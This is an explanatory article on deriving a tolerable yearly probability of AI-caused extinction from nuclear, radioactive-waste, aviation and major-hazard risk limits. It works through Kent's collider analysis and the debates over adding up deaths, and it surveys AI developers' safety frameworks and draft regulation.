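# Deriving a tolerable probability of AI extinction from nuclear, aviation, cancer and major-hazard risk limits

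## What a risk limit is, and what it means to borrow one for AI

A risk limit is the highest chance of death, or of a deadly accident, that an authority will tolerate from an activity. Regulators of nuclear power stations, aircraft, cancer-causing substances and chemical plants have published such limits for decades, but no regulator has published one for AI. Some people who argue about the dangers of AI therefore take a limit from one of these industries (the precedent) and use it to derive a tolerable yearly probability of human extinction caused by AI. Their answers range from about one in a thousand to below one in 10<sup>22</sup>, a 1 followed by 22 zeros. Most of that spread comes from choices they make in the derivation.

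### One death and many deaths

Individual risk is the probability per year that a hazard kills one particular person. A roofer with a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal fall this year has that individual risk however many other roofers there are. Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, measured by how often accidents of each size happen. Two coach companies can expose every passenger to the same individual risk but have different societal risks, because one has scattered single deaths and the other loses a full coach every ten years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews practice in several industries and finds that regulators often set separate limits for the two.

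The usual tool for societal risk is the F-N line, a line on a graph that gives the highest tolerated yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A town might tolerate a bus crash that kills ten or more once in a hundred years, and one that kills a hundred or more once in a thousand years. The formula is F = C / N<sup>a</sup>, where C sets the height of the line and −a is its slope. The town's line has a slope of −1, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. At a slope of −2 they must be a hundred times rarer, and the town would tolerate a crash that kills a hundred or more only once in 10,000 years.

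The expected deaths per year from an accident are its yearly probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. This is an average, so it need not match the deaths in any actual year. The town's ten-death crash gives 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 expected deaths a year, and its hundred-death crash gives 100 × 1/1,000, which is also 0.1. A slope of −1 therefore allows the same expected deaths per year at every accident size. A steeper slope allows fewer from larger accidents, which adds an extra aversion to them.

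The same multiplication works for extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million expected lives (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

### Limits, goals and design targets

In everyday talk, people use "limit" for three different kinds of number. A strict limit is a level that nobody may exceed, like the speed limit on a road. A goal is a level to aim for, like a runner's hoped-for finishing time, and missing it breaks no rule. A design target is a level that engineers must show one part of a system meets, as a lift maker must show that the cable will hold the required load.

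Koessler and colleagues give examples of each. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, so that figure is a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals to judge whether power plants in general need new requirements. American aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a design target for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. Anyone who uses a goal as a hard limit for AI is applying it more strictly than the regulator does, and should say so.

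Staying under a limit may not be enough either. Many regulators also require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them below the limit until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. A householder under such a duty would fit a cheap smoke alarm in an already safe house, but would not rebuild the house in concrete. Under the British nuclear figures, a risk above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep working to reduce it. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, so anyone who borrows "the British nuclear limit" for AI needs to say which one they mean.

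### Powers of ten

Small probabilities are easier to read as powers of ten. One in a thousand is 10<sup>−3</sup>, one in a million is 10<sup>−6</sup>, and each step down in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, makes the event ten times less likely. The table shows what some yearly probabilities of extinction would mean if they stayed the same for a century, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion.

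| Probability per year | In words | Chance over 100 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | one in a thousand | about one in ten | 8.3 million |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | one in a million | one in 10,000 | 8,300 |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | one in a billion | one in 10 million | 8.3 |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | one in a trillion | one in 10 billion | 0.0083 |

Borrowed limits differ so much that only their orders of magnitude are worth comparing. Whether one derivation gives 2 or 4 in a million matters little when another gives one in a trillion. The original limits vary almost as widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−11</sup> a year, depending on the industry and country.

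### What the probability counts

The quantity to derive is the annual extinction probability, p, which is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans in a given calendar year. It covers all AI worldwide and every route to extinction, including misuse and loss of control. N, the number of people who would die, is 8.3 billion, which puts extinction at the far right of an F-N graph. N excludes people not yet born, although they would count under some ethical views.

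Each part of this convention affects how strict a number looks. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk stayed about the same, even though the new figure is more than three times each of the old ones. A limit for one AI model, or for one route to extinction, would likewise have to be lower than a limit for all AI, and a monthly limit would have to be a fraction of a yearly one.

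The convention also counts the total risk from AI, not how much any one company adds, because the total is what matters for extinction. Many developers prefer to measure "marginal risk", the increase over some baseline, which may be a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that when baselines shift, the total can climb even though each step looks small.

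### Why AI has no number of its own

AI companies mostly set their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is reached when AI that improves itself achieves a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds are the usual form of acceptance criterion for the most advanced AI, whereas aviation and nuclear power state the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A capability threshold gives no probability that anyone dies, so it can't be used to calculate p. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that developers have been publishing it as if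 it were the output.

The alternative is a risk threshold, a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which Koessler and colleagues argued for in 2024. A company that releases a model accepts some chance of harm whether or not it writes the figure down, and writing it down lets other people object. A threshold measured in deaths also makes different dangers comparable, while capability thresholds set separately for biology and hacking may allow far more risk in one than in the other. And a company that sets its threshold before assessing the risk will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

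They acknowledged the main objection, which is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company facing a firm threshold has a reason to lower its estimate. They therefore recommended a compromise. An authority or company first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm and look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on in day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

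The companies do not seem to have taken the first step. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. On setting a risk tolerance the best score was Meta's, at 22%. None of the twelve expressed a tolerance as severity times probability. A few came partway by naming a size of harm. xAI's figure is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The developer Magic also put rough numbers on severe harm. None of the three tied its figure to an accepted probability. xAI gave no tolerance at all for loss of control, and Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to misalignment, the danger that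 a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Those are the dangers on which many arguments about extinction turn. (Anthropic issued a new policy in February 2026, after the scoring had closed.)

Governments have not set a risk limit for AI either. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. Under its Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories establish "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", but they choose the level themselves. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code's examples of quantitative estimates contain only placeholders, "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check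 their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

The most specific recent proposal also sets no probability. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The wording follows California's AI laws, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic推AI安全法案*, 2026). The bill uses the word "imminent" where a nuclear regulator would specify a frequency. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). As of early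 December 2026, no government has adopted a numerical tolerance for death or extinction from AI.

### Why people borrow, and what can go wrong

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many arrived at the same limit on individual risk, one in a million a year. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* observes that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. A limit borrowed from these industries therefore has some public standing, which a number made up by an AI company or its critics lacks.

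*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set the risk tolerance for AI through democratic processes and that, until they do, developers set their own. Developers would state it as probability times severity per unit of time, and would justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

*Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter argument. It collects limits for buildings, dams, aircraft, drugs and reactors on a powers-of-ten scale. If society demands such small probabilities when a few lives are at stake, the post argues, it should demand smaller ones when everyone's life is. This is hard to reject, but it gives only a ceiling. It doesn't determine how far the limit for extinction should be below the limits for skyscrapers or dams, and the derivations give different answers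 to that question.

The comparison has weak points too. A limit partly reflects what society gets in return for the risk, and Koessler and colleagues doubt that any other industry matches AI in the benefits it might bring. At a meeting held by the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD during the AI Action Summit, some participants said that AI's risks are hard to estimate because the systems are new, keep changing and have countless uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The difficulty of estimating AI's risks affects whether anyone can show that AI meets a limit, but it isn't a reason for a higher limit.

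A borrower has to settle these matters, in this order:

1. What the limit protects. The individual-risk reading sets p equal to the precedent's limit on one person's yearly risk of death, since extinction would kill each person with probability p. The event-frequency reading sets p equal to the frequency the precedent tolerates for its own worst accident, whatever that accident's size. The expected-deaths reading sets p so that p × N equals the average yearly deaths the precedent tolerates.
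2. Which precedent to use: nuclear safety goals, aviation's design target, lifetime cancer benchmarks or the F-N lines for major hazards.
3. The exposure unit, meaning what the risk is counted per, such as a year, a flight-hour, a reactor, a model release or a user.
4. Whether the result is consistent with limits that people have proposed for extinction itself, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's one in 100 million.
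5. How the benefits of AI and the cost of making it safer should move the number, if at all.
6. Which estimates of the actual risk to compare it with, and whether any developer could show that it complies.

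## Choose whether the limit protects each person or caps total deaths

For one British rule on radioactive waste, limiting total deaths instead of each person's risk changes the tolerable probability of extinction by nine orders of magnitude, or by sixteen if people not yet born are included.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear and electrical engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, saw individual and societal risk as two value systems that often conflict, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

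### Three formulas

An invented chemical works has 1,000 neighbours. Its regulator tolerates one accident that kills ten of them every 10,000 years, so the tolerated frequency f is 10<sup>−4</sup> a year and the number of deaths n is 10. Such an accident kills one neighbour in a hundred, so an average neighbour's yearly risk of death, r, is 10<sup>−4</sup> × 1/100 = 10<sup>−6</sup>. The three readings give very different values of p from these figures.

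| Reading | Formula | Result for the chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual-risk | p = r | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Event-frequency | p = f | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Expected-deaths | p = f × n / N | 1.2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> |

N does not appear in the individual-risk formula because an extinction kills everyone. A person's yearly risk from any hazard is the chance that the accident happens multiplied by the chance that it kills that person if it does. At the chemical works, the chance of being killed if the accident happens is 1/100. In an extinction it is 1, so each person's risk is p, whether 8.3 billion people are alive or 800. Setting p equal to r therefore requires no opinion about how much worse extinction is than a fire at the works, but it does rest on the value judgement that a limit should protect each person and do nothing more.

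The event-frequency reading is the hardest to defend because it sets the same limit for ten deaths as for 8.3 billion. It still gives an upper limit, because a regulator who tolerates ten deaths only once in 10,000 years would hardly tolerate extinction more often.

If the limit caps expected deaths, the works may cause an average of 10 × 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths a year, or one every thousand years. So p × 8.3 billion must also equal 0.001 deaths a year.

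### A real rule worked through

The physicist Adrian Kent applied the expected-deaths reading to a real rule during a dispute about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction. Two groups of physicists responded by calculating upper bounds on this chance from the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) asked how low a bound would have to be to be acceptable, and looked for the answer in the safety rules for other hazards.

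Kent chose a rule from the UK's National Radiological Protection Board on the disposal of solid radioactive waste. As Kent describes it, operators had to keep reducing the risk until it was below 10<sup>−6</sup> a year. The events it covered would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumed five deaths.

1. On the individual-risk reading, p = 10<sup>−6</sup>.
2. On the expected-deaths reading, the rule tolerates 10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 = 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> deaths a year, or one death in 200,000 years.
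3. Kent divided this by a world population of six billion, which gives about 8 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, and rounded it to 10<sup>−15</sup>.
4. With N = 8.3 billion the answer is 6.0 × 10<sup>−16</sup>.

The individual-risk and expected-deaths results differ by a factor of N/n, about 1.7 billion. The event-frequency reading also gives 10<sup>−6</sup> here, because Kent assumes one event kills everyone at risk. Kent concluded that an acceptable risk must be far below 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the figure is an upper limit.

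Kent changed the rule in two ways. He treated a target as a limit, and he turned a risk to one person into the risk of an event that kills five. According to *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), published by the board's successor, the Health Protection Agency, the 1992 advice capped the risk to an average member of the "critical group", the people most exposed to a single waste facility, at 10<sup>−5</sup> a year. The 10<sup>−6</sup> figure was a design target.

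The second change matters less than it may seem, because five people who each run a separate one-in-a-million annual risk have the same expected deaths per year as five people who would all die together once in a million years. The first change alters the result by a factor of ten, so starting from the 10<sup>−5</sup> cap gives 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

The least certain input is the group size of five. Kent says a critical group may contain from a few people to a few hundred. With 300 people and the 10<sup>−5</sup> cap, the tolerable probability of extinction rises to 3.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Reasonable readings of the same rule differ by a factor of 600, but even the loosest is more than a million times stricter than the individual-risk result.

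The 10<sup>−6</sup> target is best cited with its 1992 date, because the agency's 2009 advice kept the cap of 10<sup>−5</sup> but set no level at which operators could stop reducing doses.

### Adding people not yet born

Kent then counted the people who would never be born. He supposed that humanity might last the billion years the Earth has left, with a steady population of about ten billion and lifespans of a hundred years. That makes 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> lives, ten million times the number of people alive today. Dividing 10<sup>−15</sup> by ten million gives 10<sup>−22</sup>. If the population stays at 8.3 billion, there would be 8.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> future lives and the result is 6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>.

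Kent called the calculation crude. It leaves out migration to other planets, which would increase the number of future lives and make the limit even stricter. He defended it by writing that he saw no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor. He also noted that the radiological board wanted future people to have at least as much protection as people alive now.

The board's principle only partly supports Kent, because it protects people who will exist from waste they may come into contact with. Kent also needs the claim that it is a loss when people never come to exist, and he concedes that it is hard to say who bears that loss. The Health Protection Agency also advises analysts to stop calculating risks after about a million years, because assumptions about the later environment are too speculative. Replacing Kent's billion-year horizon with a million years would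 give 6 × 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Kent suggests that readers who are unsure ask themselves whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone died and the planet stayed fit for life. The immediate deaths are nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes places a high value on the people who would come later. A reader who answers no has no reason to set the limit below 10<sup>−15</sup> for the sake of those future people. Counting them divides every expected-deaths result by the same ten million, so someone comparing precedents should do it for all of them or for none.

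### The argument for multiplying by the population

Dar and colleagues, one of the two groups of physicists, put the chance of catastrophe below 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over the collider's ten-year life. That is roughly a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few Americans worry about. But for six billion people, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, or 166 with today's population.

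Kent argued that the larger number is the right one to use, because a 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

1. The cost per death does not fall as the number of deaths grows. (Economists call this concave value.) Six billion is 50 million times 120, so killing six billion people is at least 50 million times as bad as killing 120.
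2. A chance of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> is one in 50 million. The average cost of the gamble is therefore at least the cost of 120 certain deaths.
3. Sensible communities are averse to risk, which means that they regard a gamble as at least as bad as its average cost. That is why people buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit.

Step 3 is dispensable, since somebody with no aversion to risk still arrives at 120. Everything depends on step 1.

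Kent then asked what a government would have done if the collider had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He thought the government would clearly have refused permission, and guessed that most people would set the limit below about ten deaths. The risk could be called negligible only if the expected number of deaths were well below one. With N = 8.3 billion, that means a probability well below 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> for the whole experiment.

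The other group, Busza and colleagues, first described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. The journal version of Kent's paper gives their bound as one in 5,000, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. This copying error, which Kent corrected in 2015, does not affect the derivation of 10<sup>−15</sup>.

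### The reply that multiplying is absurd

Alvaro de Rujula led the panel that examined the same question for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *New Scientist* quoted him calling it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent reports no reasoning for the remark, but it could be defended in several ways.

The first is that 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> was an upper bound, not an estimate. Kent agrees, and adds that according to current physics the true risk is zero. But anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance must be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is the chance of disaster given that the expert's argument is sound. If the argument has a flaw, the true chance may be much higher.

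The collider would kill either nobody or everybody, never 120 people, but this is not a good defence either. The 120 deaths are an expected value, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. An insurer uses the same calculation when it charges at least £300 to cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £300,000 fire, although no fire would cost exactly £300.

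A more practical objection is that limits as low as 10<sup>−15</sup> would stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. Kent replied that many rules already use 10<sup>−6</sup>, and that researchers could have established a much lower bound on the collider's risk if they had tried before building it. He accepted that a policy would need rethinking if nobody could apply it consistently. Some regulators avoid the problem by ignoring any risk below a cut-off. This can fail, as Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk*, because a regulator that dismisses the risk from each chemical separately may miss a serious risk from all of them together.

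### Philosophers who refuse to add people up

The best defence of de Rujula's remark comes from contractualist moral philosophy. Contractualists judge a rule by whether any one person could reasonably reject it, and they compare people's complaints one at a time. On this view a million headaches don't outweigh one death, because no single person suffers a million headaches. "Ex ante" contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

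That version leads to the individual-risk reading. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an extinction has the same complaint as someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying from buried waste. The fact that 8.3 billion others face the same chance makes nobody's complaint any stronger. (A person might reasonably object more to extinction, which would also kill their children and end everything they had worked for. That could justify a lower p, though hardly one a billion times lower.)

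The refusal to add is hard to reconcile with accepting ordinary risks. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, concludes that two judgements most people share are inconsistent. The first is that it is wrong to cure many headaches when one could save a life instead. The second is that it is fine to cure someone's headache with a treatment that carries a tiny risk of death. If ten million people take a pill with a one-in-a-million risk of death, about ten will die so that the rest can be rid of their headaches, which is the kind of trade the first judgement forbids.

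Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk, so principles that forbid trading serious harm to one person for small benefits to many would forbid nearly all action. Fried concludes that society can regulate such risks only with principles that take into account how many people are affected. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to borrow a risk limit, because safety regulators deal with conduct that puts others at risk.

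Some positions fall between these two. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm to a few. Kent's comparison between six billion people at slight risk and 120 certain deaths has the same form. But this principle doesn't specify how many people must be at risk, or how great the risk must be, to outweigh the certain harm, so it can't produce a value of p. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes weighing both the harms that actually happen and the risks people have to live under, but this also gives no number.

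These disputes also affect the future-lives step. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that scepticism about adding up different people's claims conflicts with longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reason to favour actions that improve the far future. They conflict because each future person has only a weak complaint if we fail to reduce a catastrophic risk today. According to a *Summary* of the paper, the argument does not discount the value of future lives. Someone who adopts the individual-risk reading on contractualist grounds therefore can't also divide by ten million for the unborn, because that step requires adding up claims.

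Radiation protection uses both approaches. The individual limit covers one person's risk, regardless of how many people are exposed. If everyone on Earth lived beside a waste facility that just met the 10<sup>−6</sup> target, about 8,300 people a year would die and every facility would still comply. But the international principles that the Health Protection Agency follows also require operators to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and their doses as low as reasonably achievable. Applying only the individual limit to AI would leave out this duty to consider how many people are exposed. The individual-risk result is easier to defend as an upper limit, combined with a duty like ALARP to go lower, than as a level at which developers may stop reducing the risk.

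### An exponent for large accidents

One formula covers the event-frequency and expected-deaths readings and everything between and beyond them. Suppose that an accident with n deaths counts as n<sup>a</sup> units of harm. The precedent then tolerates f × n<sup>a</sup> units a year, and extinction would cause p × N<sup>a</sup>. Setting these equal gives

p = f × (n/N)<sup>a</sup>

When a = 0, the number of deaths has no effect and p = f. When a = 1, p = f × n/N, as in Kent's derivation. An F-N line with a slope of −a gives the same formula, so setting a above 1 adds the same extra aversion to large accidents as a line steeper than −1. The individual-risk reading differs in starting from r instead of f.

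The table applies the formula to the radioactive waste rule, with f = 10<sup>−6</sup>, n = 5 and N = 8.3 billion.

| Exponent a | An accident with 1,000 deaths counts as | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 single death | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 0.84 | about 330 single deaths | 1.8 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| 1 | 1,000 single deaths | 6.0 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 single deaths | 8.6 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
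| 2 | 1 million single deaths | 3.6 × 10<sup>−25</sup> |

In 1980 the committee that advises American nuclear regulators on reactor safety proposed the exponent 1.2 as "a small element of risk aversion", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The committee wanted to create an incentive to prevent the largest accidents. It applied the exponent only to early deaths and counted later deaths from cancer without it. The committee offered the scheme as a starting point for discussion, and the numerical guidelines that the Commission proposed in 1982 contained no such exponent. For extinction, a = 1.2 makes the limit 70 times stricter than a = 1.

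Some authorities use steeper F-N lines for major hazards, with an exponent of 2. This exponent makes the limit 1.7 billion times stricter, which is a larger effect than counting future lives, as Kent does. If only living people are counted, an exponent of about 1.76 would lower p by as much as counting future lives does.

The value 0.84 comes from a survey about road accidents, and it is a problem for Kent's argument. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 show that people mind one large accident less than the same number of deaths spread over many small ones, three show the opposite, and three are mixed. In a study of safety on the London Underground, 20% of respondents thought 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate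 accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. By contrast, 22 senior French officials showed a strong aversion to large accidents, though Rheinberger and Treich note that the officials' responsibility for local safety may have influenced them.

An exponent below 1 contradicts step 1 of Kent's argument. With a = 0.84, a 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of killing 8.3 billion people is as bad as about six certain deaths, compared with 166 when a = 1. Six is within the range that Kent guessed most people would accept.

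The surveys are weak evidence about extinction, however. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger and Treich also suggest that respondents may have been unable to feel the difference between large death tolls. Failing to feel the difference between 10,000 deaths and 20,000 isn't the same as judging that the second 10,000 matter less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they discuss, compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. The expected deaths are equal, but Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing most of a country's population does far more harm than a million separate losses of 200 people.

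Other examples differ on whether it is worse for people to share a risk of dying together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of them defective. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide up, but if they all fly together there is almost no chance that one of them will be left to mourn the others. Stefánsson imagines the only two doctors in a remote village. A half chance that both die is worse for the village than the certainty of losing one, although the expected deaths are equal. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve, which is a reason to prefer the shared risk, but also nobody to replace the dead, which is a reason to avoid it.

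The easiest value to defend is a = 1, since it matches standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money per life and ignores whether the deaths happen together. Anyone who chooses another value should publish it with the result, because over the range from five deaths to 8.3 billion, each 0.1 added to the exponent makes the limit about eight times stricter. No exponent can express the idea that extinction is a special loss, because the formula gives almost the same p for an event that kills everyone as for one that leaves a few thousand survivors. Anyone who answered yes to Kent's test question therefore needs a separate term for the lost future.

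## Derive a limit from nuclear safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. In August 1986 the NRC published a policy statement on safety goals, which expresses the tolerable risk from a plant as a small share of the risks that people living nearby already face. Applying the resulting probability directly to AI gives a different limit from applying the rule that the added risk should be a small share of existing risks.

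### The text of the 1986 goals

The statement begins with two goals in words. Individual members of the public should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health". The risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other societal risks. Two numerical objectives then serve to judge whether plants achieve these goals:

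- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

"Near" means within one mile of the site boundary for accidents and within ten miles for cancer. If nobody lives within a mile, analysts assume that somebody does. A 1983 draft drew the cancer circle at 50 miles. The Commission shrank it because a wide circle averages the people at real risk with many who would receive almost no radiation, as Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains. (Travers was then the Commission's executive director for operations.)

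The cancer objective refers to a population, but it limits each person's risk without capping total deaths. In 1985 the Commission's own advisory committee called it an individual risk goal because it was "not related to the number of persons affected". The American objectives therefore suit the individual-risk reading, and calculating expected deaths from them also requires a figure for the number of people living near the plant.

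The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living or working near a plant would then have no special concern about it. According to the Commission's 2025 history of the goals, it added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. So 0.1% is a level that should worry nobody, well below the point where a risk becomes intolerable.

### From a percentage to a probability

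To turn the percentages into probabilities, analysts multiply them by American death rates. The usual figures are these:

1. About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year. The accident objective is 0.1% of 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> a year.
2. About 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year. The cancer objective is 0.1% of 2 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> a year.

More recent death rates change the objectives only slightly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 223,000 accidental deaths and 613,000 cancer deaths in 2023, in a population of about 335 million. The annual death rates per person were therefore 6.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for accidents and 1.8 × 10<sup>−3</sup> for cancer. The objectives are one-thousandth of these rates, or 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 1.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per year.

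On the individual-risk reading, each of these figures is a value of p. The accident figure is probably the better match, because in most accounts of extinction people die sooner than they would from a cancer that appears decades later. At 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> a year, the chance of extinction over a century would be about one in 20,000, and the expected deaths would be about 4,150 a year.

About 100,000 of the accidental deaths in 2023 were poisonings, mostly drug overdoses. Without them, the recalculated accident objective would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A limit defined as a share of other risks loosens when those risks get worse, but an overdose epidemic is no reason to accept more danger from a reactor or from AI. Anyone who uses this number should therefore choose one year's death rates and not update them.

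### Core damage and large releases

The chance that a reactor kills someone a mile away is hard to calculate because the analyst has to model the failure inside the reactor, the escape of radioactive material, the weather and the evacuation. The Commission's staff therefore use supporting targets for events earlier in this chain.

One target is that severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Another is that the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, should fail in at most one in ten of those accidents. Multiplying the two gives 10<sup>−4</sup> × 0.1 = 10<sup>−5</sup> per reactor-year. That is also the usual target for a "large early release", an escape of radioactive material big and fast enough to kill people nearby before they can leave.

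Travers reports that the advisory committee considers 10<sup>−5</sup> consistent with the accident objective. The two figures match if a large early release kills one in twenty of the people living within a mile, because 10<sup>−5</sup> × 1/20 = 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

Travers warned that the core damage target could be more restrictive than the health objectives for most plants, and so recommended keeping it as a supporting target. There was some evidence for this. Around 1982, estimates of the chance of a core melt ranged from 4 to 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year (Solomon and Nelson, 1982, *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*). Reactors with that level of risk would have exceeded the core damage target several times over. Yet when the Commission looked at risk assessments for a sample of plants in 1990, the plants did better than the health objectives required.

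| American figure | What it covers | Reading | Resulting p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident objective | One person's risk of prompt death | Individual-risk | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Cancer objective | One person's risk of fatal cancer | Individual-risk | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Large early release | One reactor's yearly chance of a release | Event-frequency | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Core damage | One reactor's yearly chance of core damage | Event-frequency | 10<sup>−4</sup> |

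Core damage is a poor basis for the event-frequency reading, which requires the precedent's worst accident. It is the figure closest to what people mean by a "meltdown", the comparison Stuart Russell draws for AI, but the containment is designed to prevent a large release of radioactive material after core damage. At Three Mile Island, part of the core melted and the containment held. No comparable barrier would protect people from an extinction event, so a large early release is the better match, although even that may kill only a few people.

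The figure of 10<sup>−6</sup> per reactor-year, sometimes cited as the American nuclear standard, comes from a guideline proposed in the 1986 statement and does not follow from the 0.1% rule. The statement proposed, for the staff to study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The staff tried for years to define "large". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop trying.

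### What kind of number this is

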